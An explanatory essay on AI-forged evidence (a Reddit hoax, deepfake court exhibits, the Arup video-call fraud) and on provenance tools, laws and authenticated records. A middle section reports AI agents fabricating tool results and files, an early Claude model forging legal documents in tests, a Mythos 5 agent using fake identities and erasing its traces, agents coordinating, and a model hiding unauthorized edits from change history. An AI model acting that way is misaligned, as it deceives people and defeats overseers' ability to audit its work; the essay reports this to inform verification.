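AI-made evidence has deceived people outside experiments. The recorded cases are ones where somebody exposed or challenged the forgery, so they are better evidence of how forgeries fail than of how often they succeed.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company wrote that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from drivers who accepted anything. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes trying to confirm the story.

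Newton wrote to the author and got a reply nine minutes later. The author made frequent spelling mistakes in his messages, unlike in the post. When Newton asked him to prove who he was, he sent a photograph of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning he sent an 18-page paper, apparently from a research group at Uber, about the system behind the score. It was full of charts and formulas and marked "Confidential" on every page.

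The paper fooled Newton at first. It resembled many AI papers he had read, and he didn't know enough about the subject to see that it was nonsense. He also admits to wishful thinking, since this was the kind of story he wanted to publish. He then asked the author whether any colleagues could help him understand the paper, and the author answered, "Not really."

The answer proved little, since an honest source who feared being fired might have given it too, but it made Newton doubt the badge. He uploaded the image to Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images that Google's software produces. According to the check, Google AI had made or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also read the paper and found mistakes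 in it. He explained that companies write narrow reports on particular experiments and don't put plans to exploit drivers and evade regulators in writing.

The author's manner made him less believable, and Newton counts the spelling among the warning signs. The forged items still kept Newton interested. The paper supported every accusation in the post, including some unrelated to the score. But the same person had supplied both, so their agreement showed only that his story was consistent.

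For most of his career, Newton writes, he would have found such a document credible largely because it would have taken so long to produce. Few people would do that much work for a prank, so a long document used to have a high likelihood ratio. A hoaxer can now make the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now swamp reporters with evidence good enough to need checking. A reporter who catches every forgery still loses hours to checking them.

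The forged items fooled one reporter, who didn't publish the accusations as true. The post reached far more people with no evidence attached, and its author needed forgeries only when somebody asked for proof. It got about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reports that executives at DoorDash and Uber publicly denied that the post was about them, and that DoorDash would have responded the same way if it had known about the hoax. Not everyone who saw the post believed it, but it was plausible because the companies had a history of mistreating drivers and evading regulators.

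### A video witness in California

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in a California court. In March 2025, the plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favor without a trial. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her order, which lists nine exhibits she suspected had been made or altered with AI. Two of them were videos in which a witness named Geri Haas seemed to testify.

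Kolakowski compared these videos with another exhibit that appeared to show the real Haas. In the suspect videos, the accent, gestures and word choice were different, the mouth didn't match the speech, and the picture looped. She also found that somebody had pasted a man in color into a black-and-white photograph from a doorbell camera. The plaintiffs said that two other exhibits came from Instagram and Zoom, but both images had the same menu bar. Maridol Mendones said at a hearing in June that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them, according to passages of the order quoted by Michael Berman for the electronic-evidence group EDRM.

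The judge then made the plaintiffs answer questions under oath. Maridol Mendones declared that the Haas videos did involve AI, but said that Haas had given them to her. Kolakowski did not believe this. She pointed out that the video's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. This argument is weaker than the comparison with the real footage, because somebody could have made the video with other software on another device, and Kolakowski herself suspected that someone had added to the metadata later.

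The judge dismissed the case permanently in September 2025. She refused to reconsider in November, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. Jeffrey writes that lawyers submitted the video, but in her order the judge blamed the plaintiffs, and Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs represented themselves.

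The Haas videos did not deceive the judge, but she remained suspicious of four other exhibits and wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She considered excluding only the exhibits she could show to be fake, but decided that she or the opposing side might miss others. By dismissing the whole case, she avoided deciding whether those four were genuine. A judge with one doubtful exhibit from an otherwise honest litigant could not avoid that decision by dismissing the case.

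### Text messages in Florida

*'No one verified the evidence'* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) describes the case of Melissa Sims, who called the police during an argument with her boyfriend in November 2024. The police arrested her for battery, and a judge ordered her to have no contact with him. Police later arrested her again over text messages that she appeared to have sent him. Sims says he created them with AI. She spent two days in jail according to the paper, or 24 hours according to the Orlando television station WFTV.

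WFTV reports that phone company records proved the messages false. Sims said a judge had questioned whether anyone would knowingly send a text that could get her arrested. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charge over the messages, and a jury later acquitted her of battery. WTXL's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* apparently describes the same case without naming her. The ex-boyfriend denies creating the text, and the woman says everything presented against her was a screenshot.

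If the messages were forged, they did far more harm than the whistleblower's badge. Police arrested someone based on screenshots from the other party to a dispute, although the phone company had records that neither party controlled. But the case is weak evidence about AI, because anyone can fake a screenshot of a text message with ordinary image-editing software, and the claim that AI produced these comes from Sims.

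AI played a clearer part in another Florida case, reported by WTXL. A court in St. Petersburg found a woman guilty of using AI to create a photograph of a man she accused of burglary and rape. She admitted to police that she had lied, and said she had been depressed and wanted attention.

### A recorded meeting in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London. It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. According to the design magazine Dezeen, he was suspicious at first but was reassured by people on the call who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million).

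The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*). Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. All the money was gone by the time police heard about the fraud on January 29 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*).

According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024, police believe that the fraudsters made the video for the call in advance from public recordings of the officer. The fraudsters played it without the fake officer ever interacting with the employee, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

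The recording was therefore fabricated evidence of identity, and the familiar faces around the table were fabricated to corroborate it. They dispelled the employee's doubt. He could probably have exposed the fraud by asking the officer an unexpected question, which a recording could not answer. He could also have called head office before the first transfer instead of after the last.

### AI systems that fabricate support for their own claims

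In these cases, people used AI to forge evidence. AI systems also produce false support for their own claims, often after failing at a task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examined agents whose tools or files had stopped working. In one case, an agent searched for a drug dose and its log recorded "Dose found: None", but it still gave a confident answer. Other agents switched from the source they were supposed to use without saying so, or created a fake file to replace a missing one. Similar failures appeared in medicine, finance and public policy, and in models from different families.

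It is harder to say whether these agents lied. The study takes the logs as proof that the agents knew they lacked the information. The logs prove that this fact was available to the agent when it wrote its answer, but not that the agent believed the answer was false. Models also make many plain mistakes. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed 886 working sessions with a near-final version of its Mythos 5 model, the most frequent failure was stating an unverified guess as fact, which happened 41 times. A careless employee can do the same without meaning to deceive anyone. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation when an agent creates a file to replace one that wouldn't open.

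*DecepEval* (2026) defines an agent's deception as behavior that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. It tests for invented tool results, hidden failures and unsupported evidence of success. This definition is close to the ordinary idea of deceiving, but applying it requires judging what the agent was trying to do. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares an agent's report with a time-ordered record of the agent's actions and tool results. A misleading report counts against the agent, but an honest report of failure does not. Each task also has a version without the pressure that might tempt an agent to mislead. If an agent reports accurately without pressure but falsely under it, confusion becomes a less likely explanation.

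An early version of Claude Opus 4 produced more elaborate fabrications in tests by Apollo Research, an outside organization, according to Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's safety. Apollo found instances of the model fabricating legal documents to undermine its developers' intentions, although it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". The early version also had a fault that made it far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but believed from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other released models. The tests show that a model could attempt such forgeries in 2025, but they provide very little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use.

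The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 incident in a cybersecurity exercise that gave agents access to the live internet. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond their task and targeted real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, so that one agent seemed to be several people. When somebody questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, whose effects didn't depend on how many people seemed to support it.

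AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means. The faulty instruction can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when a legitimate solution was available. AISI is still unsure whether the agent understood that the people were real. If it thought they were characters in an exercise, it may not have intended to deceive anybody, though the maintainer would have received the same false messages.

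### When the system writes the records

Researchers discovered most of these fabrications because they had a record that the agent hadn't written. Without one, they would have had to rely on the agent's account. If the expenses agent would attach the same log whether or not it had phoned the hotel, the log's likelihood ratio is 1, and Ines can't learn from it whether the call took place, even if the log is long and gives exact times.

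*AgentDecept* can compare reports with events because the surrounding software records what each tool returns. This works only while the agent cannot change that record. Hacker News' *System Card*, an online discussion, quotes Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep those edits out of the change history, which programmers use to see who changed what. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by improper means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Whatever the model's motive, a programmer relying on the history would find no trace of the edits and have no reason to look further.

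The expenses agent could likewise alter the company's records if its job gave it access to them. Even if it never did, a clean record would be less informative, because Ines could not tell whether nothing had gone wrong or the agent had removed the signs of a problem.

Security software raised the first alert in the AISI incident when it detected unusual data leaving the test system. The agent's edits to its earlier activity did not affect that alert. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then searched the full transcripts with automated tools and had experts read them. But AISI admits that it found the behavior afterward through general monitoring, because it had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise.

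A company might ask a second agent to check the first one's work, but that adds little if the second agent reads only the files that the first one wrote. The agents might also not be independent. In the AISI runs, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5 sessions has a milder version of the same weakness. Anthropic used Claude to pick out the failures, so the count may omit mistakes that Claude doesn't recognize.

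### How common is it?

Sceptics can point out that very few cases are known. Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases, including Arup's. In another, which involved HK$200,000, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for online loans. In the third, a fake finance chief on a video call told a trading company's employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. The legislator who asked for these figures mentioned a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong over a year, but such a rise is not alarming if the starting number was tiny.

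Courts have also seen few proven cases. The law student Audrey Mitchell describes the case law on alleged deepfakes as limited, and some of her examples involve people who cast doubt on genuine evidence. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the company refused to confirm that a video of Elon Musk was authentic, arguing that his fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. The court objected that any famous person could then disown what he had actually said. JD Supra's *Objection SustAIned* says cases of litigants creating evidence with AI are only "beginning to emerge", and calls *Mendones* the most alarming example so far. The fake witness in that case spoke in a monotone, and her lips did not match her words.

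People forged the same kinds of evidence before AI. Newton recalls a 2004 television report on President George W. Bush's military service that relied on forged documents. In 2017, Russian military intelligence mixed invented emails with genuine ones in a leak about Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, and the genuine ones made the fakes more believable. Berman compares *Mendones* with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which a plaintiff relied on an image of a harassing text message. A forensic expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed the emoji in the image.

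On the other side, the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes a rise in fabricated evidence. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, told Pradelli and Mettendorf that ordeals like Sims's are becoming more frequent. These are experienced observers, but Jeffrey notes that the American legal system has no central way of tracking such incidents. According to *Deepfakes Are Entering U.S. Courtrooms*, Judge Stoney Hiljus of Minnesota has been surveying fellow judges about how often they see AI-generated evidence.

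Judges can't reliably tell whether an exhibit is fake by running it through software, either. Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, made a photograph with AI and ran it through three well-known detection programs. Their estimates of the probability that it was synthetic ranged from 1% to 62%.

Hong Kong's police figures also have gaps. Police received 2,143 reports of blackmail between January 2025 and May 2026, according to the government's *LCQ11*, an answer to the legislature in July 2026. Officials could not say how many involved AI, because police treat AI as one of many tools for committing the crime and don't count it separately.

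Businesses publish figures, but those that sell protection, such as AppZen, have an interest in making the figures alarming. AppZen's figure for AI-made receipts also can't show how many false claims companies paid.

None of these counts includes successful forgeries, which weakens the argument from small numbers. It also weakens the argument from crudeness, because crude fakes are easier to catch, so the caught ones would look crude even if most forgeries were excellent.

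The counts miss fewer cases when victims eventually notice a loss. A company that sends HK$200 million to criminals will eventually find out, however good the video was. Some firms may keep quiet, but Hong Kong's count of three cases is still reasonable evidence that very large deepfake frauds were rare there in early 2024. It is poor evidence about the years since, because the software has improved a great deal.

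A company may never notice a false hotel claim for £140. The total looks normal, so the company pays and files the forged receipt with the genuine ones. Small claims could therefore account for most successful forgeries but hardly appear in records of known forgeries.

In disputes between two people, by contrast, the person a forgery accuses knows at once that it is false. Sims knew the text messages were fake, but she needed records that would convince a prosecutor, and the charge stood for eight months.

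## What does provenance data prove about a file?

A phone adds simple provenance data to each photograph it takes, such as the time, the camera model and sometimes the location. Anyone can edit this data, as the judge in the California housing case suspected somebody had done. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examine three more reliable ways to learn where a file came from: a signed record attached to the file, an invisible mark inside the image or sound, and a database of known files. They work at Microsoft, which helped found the organization behind the signed records. This gives them a reason to praise such records, so the many weaknesses they list deserve particular attention.

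### How a signed credential works

The signed records are called Content Credentials and follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Suppose Nadia, the honest colleague with a bad reputation, photographs her hotel receipt with a phone that supports the standard, such as Google's Pixel 10. The phone creates the credential in four steps.

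1. It records statements about the file, such as the time, the device and any edits. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements assertions.
2. It calculates a hash of the image. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches.
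3. It combines the assertions and the hash and adds a digital signature, which depends on a pair of matching keys. The phone uses a secret key to make the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the secret key made it and that the signed information hasn't changed since.
4. It attaches a certificate, a document in which a recognized organization, the certificate authority, vouches for the owner of the public key.

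When Ines opens the photograph in a program that reads credentials, the program checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on a list of trusted ones. C2PA maintains one such list, which all these programs must recognize. C2PA (2025) compares the system to the certificates that let a browser confirm a website's identity. The program then calculates the image's hash and compares it with the signed one. If someone had changed the total from £140 to £240 after the phone signed the photograph, the two hashes would differ.

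### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, Ines knows whose key signed the file and that neither the image nor the statements have changed since, but not whether the statements are true. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. A caption can also be false when everything in the credential is true. Martin could photograph the hotel lobby in Leeds in the afternoon, drive home to Bristol to sleep, and caption the signed photograph to say he had stayed the night.

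He could also get a signed photograph of a forged receipt by making the receipt with an image generator, displaying it on his laptop and photographing the screen with a phone that adds credentials. The phone correctly records that its camera took the picture on Thursday morning. The signature is valid, the certificate is on the list and the hashes match. Ines's program correctly reports an unaltered photograph from a camera, even though the photograph is of a forged receipt on a screen.

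She might notice reflections or the screen's pixel grid. A phone that measured the distance to each part of the scene could show that the scene was flat, which would expose a photographed picture of a dented car but not one of a receipt, because real receipts are flat too. Martin could also avoid the screen by printing the forgery and photographing the paper. Since he can get a credential almost as easily as Nadia can, a credential barely strengthens a receipt as evidence.

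The time of signing can be more useful. C2PA's system includes trusted time-stamps, in which an outside service confirms that a signature existed at a given time. Martin can photograph a screen today, but he can't give the photograph a trusted time-stamp from last month. This could expose someone who falsely claims to have photographed a dented car on the day of the accident. It is less useful for receipts, because honest travelers often photograph them days later.

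A camera can also sign a false statement. In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera create Content Credentials. Adam Horshack, a member of an online camera forum, soon got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* reports that he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with a camera that didn't add credentials, then moved the memory card to one that did. He used the second camera's multiple-exposure function to combine the picture with a blank one taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and a public verification tool passed it as genuine. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that he didn't have to crack the camera's cryptography. Someone could have put an AI-made image through the same process.

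Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4, eight days after releasing the software, according to an email to users that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. It suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of honest photographers. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on the affected pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

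Revoking a certificate helps only if the programs that read credentials check for revocation. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available tools didn't do this by default, and Horshack's pictures failed verification only when he forced the tools to check.

Young and colleagues think credentials from ordinary computers deserve less trust than those from a company's servers. A computer's owner can usually modify any program on it, including the one that writes the statements in a credential, and so make it sign false ones. Phones protect the signing program better. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate show how secure the signing device is, but when Young and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled how to present this to users. Unless users are shown the difference, Ines could see the same symbol on a photograph from a well-protected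 phone and one from a computer that Martin controls.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A screenshot of Nadia's photograph copies the image but not the credential attached to it. An invisible watermark can survive copying because it is part of the image. Google's SynthID, which exposed the food-delivery whistleblower's badge, slightly alters pixels or sound frequencies in a pattern that people don't notice but software can find. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says such marks survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, but cites no tests.

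Text needs a different method. When several words would work equally well, the AI model favors some of them according to a secret key, and software with the key can detect the pattern. Infostart warns that rewriting the sentences, or translating them into another language and back, removes the pattern.

Fingerprint matching doesn't alter the file. A company calculates a "soft" hash of an image, which stays the same after small changes to the image, and keeps it in a database. Online services use such databases to find known images of child abuse and copies of copyrighted videos. A fingerprint can't identify a forgery that nobody has recorded, but it could show Ines that Martin's receipt is the one a colleague submitted in March.

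The three methods respond differently when somebody changes a file.

| | Signed credential | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | Attached to the file | In the image or sound | In a database |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Usually still detectable | Usually still matches |
| After someone changes one number on a receipt | Check fails | Usually still detectable | May still match |
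| Deliberate removal or evasion | Easy | Possible with skill | Possible with skill |

The third row shows that if a mark survives changes to a file, Ines can't use it to check whether anyone has changed the file. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using a watermark to find a lost credential. The watermark contains a reference number for a copy of the credential in the company's records. Software then compares the hash in that copy with the hash of the file.

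They listed 60 combinations of results that someone could get by checking the credential, watermark and fingerprint of a file that a company had made and signed on its own secure servers. Only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the file still had its valid credential, and in the other four, the watermark led to a stored credential with a matching hash. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence, because different images can have the same soft hash. Nor did a watermark when the hashes differed, as they would after a screenshot. The list doesn't show how often each combination would occur.

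A determined forger can also attack the watermark. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal contest, which removed marks almost perfectly with little damage to the images. They also cite research in which ordinary AI editing broke watermarks that could withstand compression and cropping. A forger can sometimes add a watermark where it doesn't belong, although this is harder than removing one. Young and colleagues also note that no robust watermarking technique exists for images in pure black and white, with no shades of gray, which offices often use for scanned paperwork.

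### What platforms do with credentials

Some social media sites remove the information attached to a file when people upload it, while others keep it but make it hard to find. Young and colleagues show how several platforms displayed an AI-made picture that had Content Credentials. LinkedIn showed the credential's symbol automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the user chose to add it, and viewers had to select the label to learn more. One picture can't show what the platforms usually do, and these examples don't show whether the last four would have labeled the picture if the user hadn't chosen to add a label.

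TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). But this total includes videos whose creators said they had used AI and videos that TikTok's detection systems picked out, so it doesn't show how many carry credentials or watermarks.

Cameras from Leica, Canon and Nikon have supported Content Credentials, as has the Pixel 10, but this doesn't show what share of genuine photographs carry them. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance result until the standard becomes more common.

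### What a missing mark shows

Ines learns much more from finding an AI mark on a receipt than from not finding one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one receipt photograph in ten is a forgery and software finds a mark on 40% of the forgeries but on only one in a thousand genuine photographs. A mark then raises the chance of forgery from 10% to 98%. If the software finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6%, because it also finds nothing on most forgeries.

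If new laws led to marks on 90% of forgeries, a file without a mark would have about a 1% chance of being forged. But that average would combine careless forgers with careful ones. Young and colleagues point out that malicious users of open-source models, which people can run and modify on their own computers, won't leave a mark. Martin could also remove the mark from a commercial generator's output. If Ines suspects that he would have done either, finding no mark shouldn't reassure her.

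Camera credentials are supposed to identify genuine files, but how strongly a missing credential suggests forgery depends on how many genuine photographs have one. Suppose that 10% of the photographs being checked are forged and, generously, that no forgery has a credential. If 2% of genuine photographs have credentials, a photograph without one has a 10.2% chance of being forged. If 90% of genuine photographs have them, the chance rises to 53%.

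A missing credential would then be a good reason to ask questions, but almost half of the people Ines questioned would be honest. They might have an old phone, or have sent the photograph through an app that removed the credential. Young and colleagues worry about people who record human rights abuses without access to tools that add credentials. As credentials spread, others might doubt these people's genuine recordings more. In a company, employees like Nadia would face the same disbelief.

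### AI marks on genuine photographs

A genuine photograph can have an AI mark too. Someone might use an AI tool to remove a thumb from the edge of a picture, and some photo apps make small AI edits without notifying the user. The mark is accurate, since AI did change the file, but a label that reads only "AI" could lead Ines to reject a real receipt.

Young and colleagues describe how somebody could exploit this. Suppose Lucy downloads the party photograph that contradicts her story and uses an AI tool to erase a glass in the background. The tool signs the new version and truthfully records that AI altered it. Lucy shows John the label and says the whole picture is a fake. She gains the liar's dividend because an accurate credential seems to support her false denial. Young and colleagues recommend that programs show the original picture and mark the area that changed. Lucy's trick works less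 well if John's program does this, because he can see that she was dancing in both versions.

They call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such denials. That seems too strong, given how Nikon's camera signed Horshack's picture. Other guests' photographs of the same party would also protect John.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers in Europe and California now require companies to mark what their AI systems produce. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required marks on images, sound, video and text that let software recognize the material as AI-made. An amendment that took effect in July gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), so the duty now applies to those systems too. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million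 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) lists exceptions to the duty in guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body: spelling correction, file conversion, minor cropping, very short outputs, computer code and communication between machines. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the law means. Companies don't have to mark material from before August 2.

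The Commission has also approved a code of practice, which about 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July. Signatories that build AI systems must use at least two marking techniques together, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. By February 2, 2027, they must also make their watermark detection tools work with one another. For now, Ines may have to try each company's tool in turn. Signing is voluntary, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains, but companies that choose other methods must show that those methods meet the legal requirements.

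California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, and lawmakers amended it on September 30. It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this threshold. Where technically feasible, companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio, but text is exempt. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and the time, and state whether the system created or altered the material. Companies must also offer the public a free tool for reading these disclosures.

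The version in force in August required disclosures that were "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues think this is unachievable, because skilled people can remove even the best watermarks.

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* outlines further duties that California has scheduled. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in what people upload, preserve it where technically feasible, and show it to users. This could mean that fewer credentials disappear on upload. But the rule covers data in any widely adopted format, and Young and colleagues fear that platforms will display ordinary photo metadata that anyone can edit. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in California must let users add provenance data to what they record.

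From January 2027, sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures. That will make unmarked generators harder to find, but Martin may already have one on his computer, or he could change the program to stop it adding marks.

Marking AI output also won't help much with the AI agent that invented a phone call to the hotel. A watermark in its log would show only that an AI system wrote the log, which Ines already knew.

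## When does an authenticated record settle a question?

Ines could get the record from the hotel instead of judging the copy Martin sends her, or she could accept only a copy with the hotel's digital signature. Either would give her an authenticated record, and the quality of Martin's image generator would no longer matter. Even a forged receipt that looks exactly right doesn't put a booking in the hotel's system or produce a signature that only the hotel's secret key can make.

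Signatures can also make it practical to check every receipt. Calling the hotel about a small claim may take more of Ines's time than the savings justify, but software can check each signature for almost nothing. Since 2017, Austria has required cash registers to sign the receipts they print, mainly to stop businesses from hiding sales from the tax office, but British hotels don't have to sign theirs.

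### A bank statement, sent and fetched

Suppose Martin wants to borrow £10,000 and tells a lender that he earns £3,400 a month, when he earns £2,400. He downloads a genuine statement from his bank, uses software to change the salary payments and running balances, and sends the lender the PDF. The lender's staff can look for crooked digits and add up the columns. But freelancers who reviewed forged loan documents this way cleared 87% of the files.

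In Britain, the lender can get the data through open banking, a system in which banks share a customer's account data with authorized firms if the customer agrees.

1. The lender sends Martin to his own bank's website or app.
2. He logs in there and agrees to share, say, six months of transactions from one account.
3. The bank issues a digital token that gives access to those transactions and nothing else.
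4. The lender's software presents the token to the bank's server, checks the server's certificate and receives the transactions directly.

Martin never handles the data, so he has no chance to edit it. To show a salary of £3,400, he would have to break into the bank's computers or get somebody to pay him that much every month.

Martin could still mislead the lender with an accurate bank record. A friend could send him £3,400 each month with the reference "salary" and get it back in cash. The bank would record the payments accurately, but the lender would wrongly conclude that they were wages. Martin could also connect the account that receives his wages and leave out the one he gambles from. Because he chooses which accounts the lender sees, even a record the lender fetches from the bank is partly evidence he has offered.

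The lender must also decide what to do about people who refuse to connect their bank account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in ten exaggerates his income. Nine in ten honest applicants connect their account and show the income they claimed, but only one in twenty exaggerators does so, by staging payments. Then about 0.6% of the applicants whose bank data supports their claim are lying, compared with 51% of those who don't connect an account. If the lender accepts a PDF from anyone who refuses, Martin will send the PDF. If it rejects everyone who refuses, nearly half of the people it turns away will be honest.

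### What different signatures prove

The bank could also sign the PDF, using the same kind of hash and signature as a signed photograph. The lender would then know that this exact file was signed with the bank's key. In the European Union, a "qualified" electronic signature, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. But the program that opens the file has to show what the signer saw. In 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that someone could hide content in a PDF before another person signed it and reveal it afterward, and that many common programs would not report the change.

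A verifiable credential is a signed set of facts about a person that the person keeps and shows to others. For example, a university could issue Nadia a credential for her degree. Her phone stores it along with a secret key, and the credential contains the matching public key. When an employer asks for proof, the employer's software sends a fresh random number, which the phone signs with the secret key. This stops someone else from using a copy of Nadia's credential on their own phone. The employer's software also checks the university's signature and whether the university has revoked the credential.

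Some credentials let the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest. The issuer adds a different random number to each fact, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is an adult, Nadia reveals the entry "over 18" and its random number, and the software checks that their hash is on the signed list. If the issuer hashed the facts without random numbers, anyone with the list could discover her date of birth by hashing the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match.

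A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time. The timestamping service receives only the file's hash, adds the time and signs both, so it can't confirm that the file's contents are true. A suspect could write five accounts of his evening, timestamp them all, and later produce whichever one fits the evidence. A timestamp is more useful when it dates from before anyone had a reason to lie. If two companies quarrel in June over the terms of a contract, a March timestamp on a copy of the contract shows that nobody fabricated that copy after the quarrel began.

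Mail servers often sign the emails they send, using a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The server hashes the body of each message and signs the hash together with headers such as the sender, subject and date. Anyone can check the signature with a public key listed in the internet's directory of domain names. If Martin forges a booking email from the hotel, Ines can ask him for the original message file, since a screenshot or printout doesn't preserve the signature. A valid signature would show that a server with the hotel's key signed the message, but not who typed it or whether the booking was real. She would also have to read the domain name carefully, because Martin could register one that resembles the hotel's and send emails from it with valid signatures.

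DKIM can also refute a false denial. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and some Democrats suggested that the thieves had doctored them. Security researchers then verified the signatures on many of the messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought this harmed privacy, because the signatures help thieves and blackmailers prove that stolen mail is genuine. In 2020, he asked Google to publish its old secret keys regularly. Anyone could then forge an old message with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that the message was genuine unless someone had timestamped it before Google published the key.

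### The European wallet

The EU plans to let its residents keep credentials on their phones. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes an app that holds identity documents, professional certificates and business licenses, can reveal a single fact, such as that the holder is over 18, and can make qualified signatures. Each member state must offer at least one wallet by December 24, 2026, and certain private companies must accept them a year later, but residents don't have to use one.

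Most countries will miss the deadline. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports a count that Geert Peters, a product manager at Mobile ID, gave at a conference in October. Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time, six countries had a test version, 17 said they were working on it, and Bulgaria admitted that it would be late. Peters partly blamed the European Commission for repeatedly changing the technical specifications. By December 2, a Latvian official said that practically no country would be ready, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

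The two accounts may differ because a country can release an app before anyone has certified it. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that the Commission's register listed no certified national wallet a few weeks before the deadline. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat expected that countries might not meet all the formal requirements until late 2027. Companies also have to register before they can request data from a wallet, and those based outside the EU can't. For now, a European lender can't count on its customers having a wallet.

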